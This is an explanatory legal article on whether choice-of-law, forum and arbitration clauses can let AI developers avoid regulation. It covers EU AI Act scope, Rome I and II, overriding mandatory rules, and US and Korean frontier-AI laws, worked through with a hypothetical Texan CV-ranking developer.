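# Choosing permissive AI rules by contract: governing law, courts and arbitration across borders

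## What a contract clause can and cannot choose

When companies from different countries sign a contract, they can usually choose which country's law applies to it and who will decide their disputes, a freedom lawyers call party autonomy. Companies that develop, sell or use artificial intelligence (AI) rely on it as any exporter does. A licence for an AI system may choose the law of one country, send disputes to an arbitration centre in another, and limit what the developer will pay if the system causes a loss.

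Countries regulate AI very differently, and a company that can choose the law governing its contract might hope to choose its AI rules too. How far that works depends on who made the rule. *Private ordering* means the rules that parties make for themselves by contract, licence or terms of service, such as a cap on damages or a developer's ban on using its model to write malware. State law, such as a statute that requires safety tests before a product goes on sale, applies even to companies that never agreed to it.

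The usual argument for party autonomy is that if the parties choose no law, the applicable law depends on which court hears the dispute, so neither side can be sure in advance what it has agreed to. HCCH's *Principles on Choice of Law in International Commercial Contracts* (2015), a non-binding code from the Hague Conference on Private International Law (an intergovernmental body that drafts treaties on cross-border disputes), adds that the parties may know best which law suits their deal. The code covers only contracts in which each side acts in its trade or profession. Its drafters excluded consumers and employees, whose bargaining power they presumed to be weaker. The code requires no link between the chosen law and the parties, so it allows a Texan company and a Spanish one to choose Singapore law.

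### The clauses

A *governing-law clause* names the country or state whose law decides disputes about the contract, such as "Singapore law governs this contract." In SIAC (2022), the Singapore International Arbitration Centre recommends a one-sentence clause with a blank for the country. Under the Hague code, the chosen law settles what the contract's words mean, whether the contract is valid, how much a party owes for breaking it, how long the other side has to bring a claim and who has to prove what. These are all matters between the people who signed. The commentary to the code limits the "rights and obligations" that the chosen law controls to contractual ones, plus liability that arises while the parties are still negotiating.

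A *forum-selection clause* names the court in which the parties must bring their disputes, for example "The courts of Singapore will decide any dispute about this contract." Choosing a law does not choose a court, and a judge in Madrid can apply Singapore law. The forum clause can also have its own governing law. In its drafting guidance, the Singapore International Commercial Court (SICC, 2024) suggests Singapore law for clauses that send cases to it, because this makes it easier for the parties to submit effectively to its jurisdiction.

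An *arbitration agreement* sends disputes to private adjudicators instead of the ordinary courts: "Three arbitrators will finally decide any dispute connected with this contract, under SIAC's rules." The model clause on the Singapore Courts website covers "any question regarding its existence, validity or termination", so the arbitrators may have to decide whether a contract ever existed. Hearings are normally private, and the parties can agree to keep the whole dispute confidential.

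The *seat* is the legal home of the arbitration, and a contract might say, "The seat of the arbitration is Singapore." Courts at the seat supervise the proceedings and can annul the *award*, which is the tribunal's binding decision. The arbitrators could hear witnesses in Madrid or by video and the seat would still be Singapore. The contract might also say, "The award is final and both sides will comply with it." If the loser does not pay, the winner can take the award to a court in a country where the loser has assets. Treaties oblige the courts of most countries to enforce it, with some exceptions.

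Governing law, courts and arbitration are separate choices, though drafters tend to put them together at the end of a contract and readers easily confuse them. The arbitration agreement can also have its own governing law. In the 2025 version of its model clause, SIAC (2025) advises parties to name that law, since it may determine whether the agreement is valid and which disputes arbitrators may hear. A single licence could have New York law for the contract, English law for the arbitration agreement and a seat in Singapore.

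### Forum shopping, regulatory arbitrage and leaving

*Forum shopping*, usually a pejorative term, is choosing the court, tribunal or legal system that one expects to give the most favourable result. Bookman (2016), in *The Unsung Virtues of Global Forum Shopping*, separates this broad meaning from two narrower ones, in which a litigant chooses a court for improper motives or chooses one with little connection to the dispute. She finds the motive test circular because courts condemn a choice made for "forum-shopping reasons", and those reasons look much like the ones behind any sensible litigation tactic.

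Bookman's example is *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno*, a US Supreme Court case about an aeroplane built in Pennsylvania that crashed in Scotland. A lawyer for the Scottish families sued in a California state court. The defendants moved the case to a federal court, then to Pennsylvania, and then persuaded the courts to dismiss it on the ground that it belonged in Scotland, where the families never filed again. On the broad definition, both the families and the defendants were forum shopping. A clause that names Singapore is also forum shopping, but both sides agree to it before any dispute arises. Bookman notes that some scholars praise forum shopping by contract for encouraging governments to compete by offering better laws.

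In *regulatory arbitrage*, a company changes the facts of an activity so that lighter rules apply, while the substance stays much the same. In *The Law of Two Prices*, Partnoy (2019) describes it as exploiting the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment. The legal scholar Victor Fleischer, in an abstract posted on TaxProf Blog (*Fleischer*, 2010), likewise describes parties restructuring a deal to exploit that gap.

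*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI example of arbitrage, in which a company wants to stay outside the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, and still earn money from Europe. The company runs its models outside the EU and sends their output to people who are also outside the EU. Those people make a decision, and only the decision reaches European users. The company can then argue that nobody in the Union is using the output of an AI system. That argument might fail because, as the paper acknowledges, the Act's drafters partly foresaw the manoeuvre and declared in the preamble that the law should cover output intended for use in the Union. This kind of arbitrage differs from a governing-law clause because it changes the facts to which a regulator must apply the law. The clause changes which law governs disputes between the signatories,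 without changing the product or its use.

Many writers also use "regulatory arbitrage" to describe moving a business. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019) includes companies that move across borders, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the term as firms relocating to avoid stricter rules. OpenAI used it in the same sense when it warned, in a passage that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes, that arbitrage would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. Relocation is better treated separately from choosing rules by contract. Moving a laboratory or headquarters changes where people work, where the company pays tax and which government can send inspectors, and it costs far more than drafting a clause. The company may also gain little if it keeps selling to the same customers, because many product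 rules apply where the product is sold.

A developer that stops supplying Spain has no Spanish product rules to avoid, and its product brings Spanish residents neither risks nor benefits. The hard cases arise when a developer keeps selling the product there and changes only the paperwork.

### Duties to the state and claims between private parties

Suppose a statute requires an AI developer to test its system, report serious incidents and pay a fine if it fails to do either. The developer owes those duties to the state, so its customer cannot release it from them. Nor can the customer waive a ban on selling the product. But if one company has a claim for money against the other, the two can agree to cap it, send it to arbitrators, put it under foreign law or settle it confidentially.

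The U.S. Supreme Court drew this line in *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002). When Eric Baker applied to work at the restaurant chain, he signed a form promising to settle "any dispute or claim" about his employment by binding arbitration. He started as a grill operator in August 1994. Sixteen days later he had a seizure at work, and the company soon dismissed him. Baker never went to arbitration. He complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law on discrimination at work, and the agency sued in its own name. It sought a court order against the company's practices, as well as back pay, reinstatement and damages for Baker.

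Waffle House replied that Baker had agreed to arbitrate. A federal appeals court held that the agency could seek an order to protect the public but could not go to court to recover money for Baker, because that claim served mainly a private interest. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, reasoning that the agency had not signed the form and that the federal arbitration statute makes courts enforce private agreements to arbitrate but does not limit where an outsider may sue. Congress had also made the agency "the master of its own case", free to decide whether the public interest justified the effort. The majority conceded that the appeals court's reasoning might have been persuasive if the agency had needed Baker's consent to sue.

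So the answer depended on who was suing and under what authority, even where the money would go to Baker. If he had accepted a settlement or made no effort to limit his losses, though, the agency might have recovered less for him. The decision interprets American statutes and binds nobody in Europe, but it starts from the principle that a contract binds those who agreed to it, which is ordinary contract law almost everywhere.

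European AI law keeps public duties and private claims in different instruments. Public authorities enforce the AI Act by monitoring the market and imposing fines, which according to Yew and colleagues can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide revenue. People harmed by a system may complain to an authority, but EAPIL's *The EU AI Act and Private International Law* (2024) finds no basis in the Act for them to sue. They need other law for that, such as the revised Product Liability Directive. According to Poesen's *Jigsaw Pieces Falling into Place* (2025), the directive gives a civil remedy to people who suffer certain types of damage from AI systems.

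Contracts cannot change some legal duties and can freely change some claims, but much of the law in between is disputed. Some laws apply only by default. A company can opt out of the United Nations convention on international sales, for instance, by choosing the law of a country that never ratified it, such as the United Kingdom. Most federal law in the United States is mandatory. Nobody can opt out of the tax code, the wire-fraud statute or civil rights laws, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Opting Out of Federal Law I*. Disputes arise over statutes that give a private person a right and forbid that person to waive it. The person still has to enforce the right somewhere, and a contract may send the case to a foreign tribunal that applies other law. In American courts, a foreign governing-law clause cannot defeat such a right by itself. Combined with a clause naming a foreign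 court, it sometimes can, according to the blog's second post, *Opting Out of Federal Law II* (2025).

### A Texan developer, a Spanish employer and an applicant in Madrid

A developer in Texas licenses an employer in Spain to use a system that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. Their licence contains a Singapore governing-law clause, an arbitration agreement with its seat in Singapore, a promise of confidentiality, and a clause capping the developer's liability at the fees the employer has paid. A woman in Madrid who has never heard of the developer applies for a job with the employer. The system marks her down for a gap in her employment when she was on maternity leave, and the employer rejects her without an interview.

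The AI Act calls the developer the *provider*, the party that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the employer the *deployer*, which uses the system professionally. The European Commission lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among the Act's high-risk uses, which face the strictest requirements short of a ban. The software may still be high-risk if a recruiter takes the final decision. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) summarises draft Commission guidelines under which a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision.

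The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the high-risk duties for recruitment systems now start on 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the duties generally do not apply to systems already in use before that date unless their design changes significantly. This example therefore assumes that the Spanish employer first uses the system in 2028.

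Four claims could follow.

1. *The regulator against the developer.* Spain's market surveillance authority concludes that the developer skipped checks the Act requires, and moves to fine it and take the system off the market. The authority did not sign the licence. Can the choice of Singapore law, the arbitration agreement or the cap affect what it does? And if they cannot, how does Spain collect a fine from a company whose assets are in Texas?

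2. *The employer against the developer.* The employer has compensated the applicant and thrown out the software, and it wants its money back. Both companies signed the licence, and the clauses were meant for precisely this quarrel. Does the cap hold even if the developer broke European law? Would arbitrators sitting under Singapore law take that law into account, and would a court in Spain or Texas enforce their award?

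3. *The applicant against the employer.* She alleges discrimination and misuse of her personal data. The licence is a contract between two other parties, so the first thing to ask is whether the employer can rely on any of it against her. The second is whether she agreed to something else. Employers can put terms on a careers page, much as Waffle House put an arbitration agreement in its application form.

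4. *The applicant against the developer.* These two have no contract of any kind. The commentary to the Hague code, discussing debts that a creditor has transferred to someone new, observes that party autonomy "tells us little" about the law between people who have not contracted with each other. Can the developer nonetheless hold her to Singapore law, or to a cap measured by fees that somebody else paid? If it cannot, she still needs a law that gives her a claim against the developer and covers the kind of harm she suffered, which for a lost chance at a job is far from certain.

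## AI duties that apply whatever the contract says

The law that governs a contract depends largely on what the parties wrote, but whether a regulatory statute applies to a company depends on facts the legislature chose, such as where the company sells its product, where somebody uses the results, or how much computing power went into training a model. A company can sometimes change those facts by giving something up, but not by naming Singapore law in a licence.

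### Who falls under the EU AI Act

Article 2(1) of the AI Act, reproduced with definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, lists who the Act covers, starting with providers that place an AI system on the Union market or put one into service there, wherever they have their offices. Placing on the market means making a product available in the Union for the first time. Putting into service means supplying a system directly to a deployer for its first use, or starting to use one's own. The Article also covers anyone who places a *general-purpose AI model* on the Union market, meaning a model that can perform many distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Providers are covered even if they charge nothing.

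This entry covers the Texan developer as soon as it supplies its CV-ranking system to the Spanish employer. The employer falls under the next entry, which covers deployers established or located in the Union.

The Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the Union "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". This rule mentions only AI systems, so a company that supplies a general-purpose model takes on the duties for such models only if it places the model on the Union market.

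The rest of the list consists of importers, distributors, manufacturers that sell an AI system under their own name as part of another product, the representatives of foreign providers, and affected people in the Union. The rejected applicant in Madrid belongs to the last group, which has rights under the Act but no duties. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, so a developer could work on a model in Texas for years before the Act applied to it.

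### Hiring a contractor abroad

The legislators wrote the output rule with outsourcing in mind. The European Commission's *Recital 22* gives the example of a company in the Union that hires a company elsewhere to do work with a high-risk AI system. The contractor could lawfully receive data from the Union, run the system abroad and send back the results, without anyone selling or using the system in the Union. The recital lists preventing this circumvention among the reasons to cover foreign companies.

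Suppose the Spanish employer cancelled its licence and paid a recruitment firm in Houston to rank the CVs instead. The firm runs the developer's system on its own servers and emails a shortlist to Madrid. Because the employer uses the shortlist in Spain, the Act covers the Houston firm as deployer and the developer as provider.

It is less clear whether the employer is a deployer, meaning someone "using an AI system under its authority". The employer can argue that only the Houston firm uses the system, and Spain's regulator could answer that the firm works to the employer's orders. If that answer failed, only the two companies in Texas would have the duties of provider and deployer.

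The article and the recital also differ in a way that *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) describes as slight but material. The article requires only that somebody use the output in the Union, while the recital refers to output "intended to be used" there. Recitals help courts interpret EU legislation but cannot override its articles, so a company that never intended its output to be used in Europe cannot be sure that the recital will protect it.

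### A credit score that travels to Spain

A company in Texas uses an AI system to produce credit scores for a bank in Mexico City. In 2028 the system scores a woman applying for a loan in Mexico. She later moves to Madrid and applies for a mortgage from the bank's Spanish subsidiary, which finds the old score in the group's files and turns her down. Credit assessment is a high-risk use, and the National Law Review lists it among those whose rules start in December 2027.

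The scoring company never offered its system in the Union, so it did not place it on the Union market. The subsidiary is in the Union, but all it did was read a number that another company's system had produced, and it may not be a deployer either. (If it could log in and request new scores, it would be using the system, and the Act would plainly cover it.)

The output rule remains. Read literally, it covers both the scoring company and the Mexican bank, because the subsidiary used the score in Madrid. The recital's aim of protecting people located in the Union supports this reading. The recital's reference to intention weighs against it, because when the company produced the score, nobody intended it for use in Europe and nobody in the Union had ordered it.

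The literal reading also leads to an odd result, because one unplanned reuse could put the scoring company in breach of duties it had no reason to perform before launch. Providers of high-risk systems must do much of their compliance work by then. EAPIL anticipated this problem, noting that providers would have to foresee where people might use a system's output as well as the system itself.

A sensible court would probably look at what each company knew. The Mexican bank shares its files with the subsidiary, so it can hardly call a European use unforeseeable. The scoring company has a good defence to the first reuse, but a weaker one if the contract lets the whole banking group use the scores or if the company keeps supplying them after learning about the mortgage. A contract term can therefore be evidence of what the company intended, even though the parties cannot exclude the Act by agreement.

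### A representative in the Union

Because regulators in the Union cannot easily question a company abroad, the European Commission's *Article 22* requires a provider outside the Union to appoint an authorised representative in the Union, by written mandate, before making a high-risk system available there. The representative keeps the provider's contact details and key compliance documents for ten years, gives the authorities information they request, and cooperates when they act to reduce a risk. The authorities may deal with the representative instead of the provider. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately inform the authority.

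Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54* contains a similar duty for foreign providers of general-purpose models. It exempts free and open-source models whose parameters are public, unless they present systemic risks.

The mandate is a contract, but the Act sets its minimum contents. The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs in order to comply. The European Union's July 2026 amendment made breaches of that requirement subject to a fine.

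Article 22 has a gap, at least as worded. It requires a provider to appoint a representative before making a system available on the Union market. The company that scored the woman in Mexico has not made its system available on that market, so it seems to need no representative even if the output rule covers it. The Houston recruitment firm needs none because the duty applies to providers and the firm is a deployer.

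### Copyright and training abroad

EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rightsholder has opted out. Milejska (2026), in *Copyright law in European Union law and artificial intelligence*, gives the example of a website that opts out through a machine-readable file. Under the AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose model must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and respecting such opt-outs. According to the European Commission's *Recital 106*, this duty applies wherever the model was trained, so that no provider gains an advantage in the EU by working to lower standards elsewhere.

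The recital is hard to apply because each country's copyright law protects works only within its own territory. In an infringement lawsuit, a court in the Union applies the law of the country for which the owner seeks protection. A French publisher may therefore have no claim under French copyright law over copies that a developer made on a server in Texas, even if the developer ignored the publisher's refusal. Milejska describes the copyright policy as a public-law condition of market access, separate from a private lawsuit. The Commission could still fine the developer for lacking a proper policy.

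MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) calls this problem an "extraterritorial gap". Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* explains that the recital's explicit reference to training abroad concerns only the copyright policy, not the Act's separate duty to publish a summary of the training data.

### What applies in December 2026

The July 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules but did not suspend the rest of the Act. The general start date stayed at 2 August 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026).

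Several sets of duties are therefore in force. The first bans, on practices such as social scoring, have applied since 2 February 2025, and the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and labelling deepfakes, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* lists two more rules that took effect on 2 December 2026. Certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, are now banned. Providers of older systems that generate text, images, audio or video must now mark the output as artificial, because their grace period has ended.

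The high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027 for AI used in recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duty to appoint a representative for a high-risk system is one of these rules, so it starts on the same dates.

The delay gives developers more time to use the exemption for systems already on the market whose design stays the same. According to the amendment's preamble, a provider that lawfully sells even one copy before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements. A developer that wants to avoid the high-risk rules might gain more from an early first sale in the Union than from any governing-law clause.

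### Fines and who imposes them

The EU AI Act's top fine of €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, applies only to banned practices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) gives a maximum of €15 million or 3 per cent for most other breaches, including breaches of the high-risk duties. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two figures.

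Member states set the penalty rules, and national authorities enforce most of the Act. The European Commission enforces the rules for providers of general-purpose models and can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. Under Article 101, it can also fine a provider that refuses to give it access to a model for evaluation.

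The July 2026 amendment gave more of this work to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Office alone now supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider or another company in its group. It can impose the fines itself and add daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover until a company complies. So if the Texan developer built its CV-ranking system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the developer and the Spanish authority would supervise only the employer. The running example assumes that the developer used someone else's model, or none, and that the Spanish authority can act against both companies.

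### California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to far fewer companies. Both cover *frontier models*, which are trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers of frontier models must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if someone is in imminent danger. Neither law would cover a company that only makes software for ranking CVs.

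Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* shows that the two statutes differ in geographic reach. New York's law, with the amendments Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated before signing it in December 2025, covers only models "developed, deployed, or operated in whole or in part in New York". A Texas laboratory that offers its model to customers in Manhattan meets that test. California's law has no such limit, and whether it applies depends on what the developer trained and how much it earns. California still cannot enforce it against every laboratory in the world, because its attorney general has to bring a civil action, and an American court can hear one only if the defendant has a sufficient connection with the state.

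California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026 and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's is due to start on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York will also require large developers to file a statement with its Department of Financial Services naming their owners, offices and three contact people. California's law bars developers from using contracts to stop their safety staff from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities.

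South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Article 4 extends it to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, which is potentially a looser test than requiring a sale or a use. Foreign companies with no address in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if they exceed certain revenue or user thresholds. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government has said it will impose no fines for at least the first year.

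### Victims without a claim and fines without a payer

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives the rejected applicant no general right to sue, but once its high-risk rules apply, she can ask the employer to explain the system's role in its decision. The Act's preamble preserves her rights under other EU laws, including those on data protection, employment and defective products. The Commission proposed a directive to make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025. New York's law rules out private lawsuits.

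Regulators' coercive powers mostly stop at the border. The AI Office can enter and search a company's premises, seal its records and question its staff, but only in the Union. It can fine a company in Texas, but American courts have traditionally refused to collect fines for foreign governments, and European privacy regulators have imposed fines they could not collect. An authorised representative gives the regulator someone to contact, but Article 22 does not require the representative to hold money for the provider's fines.

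A regulator has more power over a company that wants to keep selling in its country. Spain's authority can order the CV-ranking system off the market, and the employer would have to comply because it has offices and bank accounts in Spain. The developer would then lose its Spanish income even if it never paid the fine. The company that scored the woman in Mexico has no Spanish customers, so the authority would have little leverage over it. The authority could tell the subsidiary to stop using the scores, but only if the Act covers the subsidiary.

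## Governing-law clauses and mandatory rules

A choice of Singapore law cannot stop Spain's regulator from fining the Texan developer, but it may well decide how much the developer owes its customer, the Spanish employer. If the licence contains no arbitration agreement and the employer sues in Madrid to get its money back, the judge must first work out which country's law to apply.

### How a European court treats the chosen law

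The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), known as Rome I, applies in every EU country except Denmark. It covers contractual obligations in civil and commercial matters but not administrative ones, so it does not affect the regulator's fine. Under Article 3(1), the law that the parties chose governs their contract. Like the Hague code, Rome I requires no link between that law and the deal, and the parties may choose the law of a non-EU country. The judge would therefore start from Singapore law to interpret the licence, decide whether the liability cap is valid and assess the damages.

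The governing-law clause may make little difference to the employer, because the judge would probably apply Texas law without it. If the parties had chosen no law, Article 4 would normally lead to the law of the place where the supplier has its central administration, and the supplier of a software licence is the developer. To get Spanish contract law, the employer would have to show that the licence was manifestly more closely connected with Spain.

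Rome I limits the choice of law when the clause is the only foreign element of the deal. If a developer in Barcelona licensed the same software for use in Madrid, Article 3(3) would preserve every Spanish rule that parties cannot exclude by agreement, even under a Singapore governing-law clause. Spain's Civil Code, for instance, voids an advance waiver of liability for deliberate wrongdoing. If the developer were in Paris, Article 3(4) would preserve mandatory EU rules, because all the other relevant elements would be within the Union. Neither limit applies to the Texan developer's licence, because the developer is outside the EU. Germany's controls on standard terms between businesses also generally do not apply when a cross-border contract chooses another law.

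A Texan developer that sold through an Irish subsidiary would be a harder case. The employer could argue that the deal was wholly European, and the subsidiary could answer that the software ran on servers in Texas. In 2016 the English Court of Appeal, applying the treaty that preceded Rome I, took a broad view of what counts as foreign. Portuguese transport companies had bought interest-rate swaps from a Portuguese bank under English law. The court held that the companies could not rely on Portuguese mandatory rules, because the swaps used an international standard form and the bank had matching contracts abroad. If other courts followed that approach, an AI licence would need few foreign elements to count as international.

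Consumers have stronger protection. Suppose a woman in Seville subscribes to a Texan company's chatbot for her own use, under terms that choose Texas law. If the company directs its business to Spain, the choice is valid under Article 6, but she keeps the Spanish consumer protections that no contract can remove. *Issues of conflicting laws* (Henckel, 2023) summarises how the EU's Court of Justice decides whether a company directs its business to a country. The company must have shown that it wanted customers there, and the site's language, currency and domain name can all be evidence of this. A website that people there can open is not enough on its own. In a 2016 case about Amazon's terms, the court also held that a governing-law clause can be unfair if it gives consumers the impression that only the chosen law protects them.

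### Overriding mandatory provisions

Most mandatory contract rules give way to the parties' chosen law when a contract has a real foreign element and both sides are businesses. Article 9 of Rome I makes an exception for *overriding mandatory provisions*, which are rules "regarded as crucial by a country for safeguarding its public interests" to such an extent that they apply to every situation within their scope, whatever law governs the contract. The preamble reserves them for exceptional circumstances and requires courts to read the category more narrowly than that of ordinary mandatory rules. According to the Max-EuP 2012 encyclopaedia entry *Overriding Mandatory Provisions*, such rules pursue a state's public, economic and social policies and do not serve to balance the contracting parties' interests.

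The European Court of Justice has not always kept to that distinction. In *Ingmar GB Ltd v Eaton Leonard Technologies Inc* (2000), a British company had worked as the sales agent of a Californian manufacturer under a contract governed by California law. When the manufacturer ended the contract, the agent claimed the payment that an EU directive guarantees to commercial agents. The court held that the agent was entitled to the payment because it had done its work in a member state. Although the payment rule appears to balance the interests of two businesses, the court reasoned that the directive also protected fair competition across the internal market, and that a foreign company could not escape it simply by choosing another law in the contract.

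The agent's place of work also limited the protection. Legalmondo's *Commercial Agents outside the EEA* (2017) reports a later ruling that agents working outside the European Economic Area have no mandatory right to the payment.

The European Court of Justice considered a conflict between the laws of two member states in *United Antwerp Maritime Agencies (Unamar) NV v Navigation Maritime Bulgare* (2013). A Belgian agent worked for a Bulgarian shipping company under a contract governed by Bulgarian law, which gave agents the minimum protection that the directive required. Belgian law gave them more. The court held that a Belgian judge could apply Belgian law instead only if a detailed assessment showed that Belgium's legislature considered the extra protection crucial. The judge had to consider the law's wording, structure and purpose, and the circumstances of its adoption.

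National AI laws could raise the same problem. If Spain added its own protections to those in the AI Act, a Spanish court could not apply them to a contract governed by Irish law merely because they were Spanish and stricter.

A court may also face the mandatory rules of a country other than its own. Article 9(3) allows it to give effect to the rules of the country where the parties have to perform the contract, if those rules make performance unlawful. In *Nikiforidis* (2016), a teacher at a Greek state school in Nuremberg had an employment contract under German law. He sued in Germany for the pay he lost when Greece cut public salaries by statute during its debt crisis. The Court of Justice held that German judges could not apply the Greek statutes as law, because Greece was neither the country of the court hearing the case nor the place of performance. They could still treat the statutes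 as facts if German contract law made those facts relevant.

Suppose the United States banned exports of the developer's software and the developer stopped supplying it. If the licence required performance only in Spain, the judge in Madrid could not apply the American ban as law, although the ban might still excuse the developer under Singapore law. If the developer had to run the system on servers in Texas, it could argue that Texas was also a place of performance, and a judge who agreed could choose to apply the ban.

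Article 21 adds a public policy exception, which allows a court to refuse to apply a rule of the chosen law if the result would be manifestly incompatible with the basic principles of the court's own country.

### Whether the AI Act's duties qualify

Article 2 of the AI Act defines the Act's international reach without mentioning the law that governs a contract. According to EAPIL, this gives the Act "an international mandatory nature". Fossati's *AI Systems and Product Liability in the EU* cites a stronger claim by the legal scholar Benedetta Cappiello. She argues that courts should apply the Act as overriding mandatory rules, in place of less protective foreign law, because it protects the Union's crucial interests and fundamental values. *Ingmar* supports her view. The Act's rule on outsourcing would also achieve little if a company could avoid the Act with a governing-law clause.

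The case against treating the Act's duties as overriding mandatory provisions starts from the kind of law the Act is. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in a guide for American lawyers, explain that its core comes from Europe's product safety regime. Henckel, writing about the draft, classes it as public law because it mainly sets conditions for entering the market and does not regulate relations between private parties. Authorities enforce it, and it contains little about how a breach affects a contract. Overriding mandatory provisions displace rules of the chosen contract law, but many of the Act's duties have no counterpart in that law to displace.

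Melcher (2020), in *Substantive EU Regulations as Overriding Mandatory Rules?*, offers a method for deciding which provisions are overriding, although the paper predates the Act and takes its examples from data protection and air travel. She argues that a regulation cannot be overriding as a whole, so each provision must be tested separately. A rule on administrative fines is purely public law, so it falls outside Rome I and no choice of law affects it. If a rule does affect private parties, a broad international reach suggests that it is overriding, but it must also serve an important public interest. She thinks the right to compensation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, would probably pass this test because data protection is a fundamental right, but she doubts that an air passenger's right to compensation for a cancelled flight would.

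By the same method, the AI Act's fines apply without relying on Article 9. The rejected applicant's right to an explanation would probably qualify under Article 9, because she holds it against the employer and it protects her fundamental rights. Duties such as supplying the employer with instructions for use are harder to classify, because they are part of a public safety regime but also determine what one company must deliver to another. If the licence released the developer from this duty, a Spanish court would have good reason to ignore the release, because the employer needs the instructions to supervise the system and protect applicants.

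Melcher sees a further problem with the wording of Article 9, which refers to rules that "a country" regards as crucial, because the EU is not a country. She also points out that *Unamar* concerned national rules that went beyond the directive, so it does not show that an EU regulation can qualify under Article 9. She prefers to rely on Article 23 of Rome I, which gives priority to special choice-of-law rules elsewhere in EU legislation. On her reading, these include provisions like Article 3 of the GDPR, which sets that regulation's territorial scope. Article 2 of the AI Act has a similar structure, and Henckel suggests that it may take priority on this basis over Rome II, the parallel regulation on non-contractual claims.

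Melcher concedes that the choice between these routes is mostly one of method, because the EU rule applies under all of them. That still leaves open what a court should do with the rest of the contract. No court has yet had to decide this for a licence like the employer's, because the high-risk duties start only in December 2027.

### A contract that breaks the Act

The AI Act has no general rule that makes a non-compliant licence void. Rome I leaves the validity of a contract and the consequences of nullity to the governing law. So even a judge in Madrid who applied the Act as an overriding rule might need Singapore law to decide who keeps the licence fees.

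The easiest case is a contract to supply a banned system, such as one for social scoring. No court in the EU could properly order the supplier to deliver it. At the other extreme, a developer might file a compliance document late. Cancelling a working licence for that would be excessive, and a fine would deal with the breach.

Selling a recruitment system without the required checks falls between these cases. If Spanish law governed the licence, the Civil Code would make the licence void for breaking a mandatory rule, unless that rule provided for a different consequence. The developer could argue that the Act provides one in the form of fines and withdrawal from the market. The employer could reply that a fine paid to the state does not help a customer left with software it cannot lawfully use. If Singapore law governed the licence, the judge would have to apply Singapore's doctrine on illegal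 contracts.

The liability cap is likely to survive all this. Even if the developer skipped its tests, the Act does not determine how two companies should share the loss, so it gives the judge no rule to replace the cap. The employer would need an argument from Singapore law or have to persuade the judge that enforcing the cap offended Spanish public policy. That would be difficult in a contract between two businesses.

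Illegality under European law can also still matter when the parties choose a law outside Europe. English courts have long refused to enforce a promise to do something that is illegal in the country where the parties must do it. Singapore's contract law grew out of English law, so a developer that sued there to make the employer keep using a banned system would probably lose too.

### Harm outside a contract

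The applicant has no contract with the developer. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007), known as Rome II, determines which law governs most non-contractual claims. Its general rule, in Article 4(1), selects the law of the country where the damage occurs, wherever the defendant acted. The applicant lost her chance of a job in Madrid, so Spanish law should govern her discrimination claim against the developer even though it built the system in Texas. Spanish law should also govern her claim against the employer, since she and the employer are both in Spain. Rome II excludes violations of privacy, so national choice-of-law rules may determine which law governs her complaint about personal data.

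Article 14 of Rome II allows anyone to agree on a different law after harm has occurred. Before then, a choice is valid only if all the parties are pursuing a commercial activity and have freely negotiated the agreement. The choice also cannot prejudice the rights of third parties, so the employer and the developer cannot impose Singapore law on the applicant. A clause on the employer's careers page would fail as well, because a job applicant is not pursuing a commercial activity.

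The two companies may choose the law that governs claims between them, such as negligence. A clause that mentions only "this contract" might not cover such claims, and standard terms that the developer refused to change might not count as freely negotiated. The developer could also invoke Article 4(3), which lets a court depart from the general rule when a claim is manifestly more closely connected with another country. An existing contract between the parties can supply that connection.

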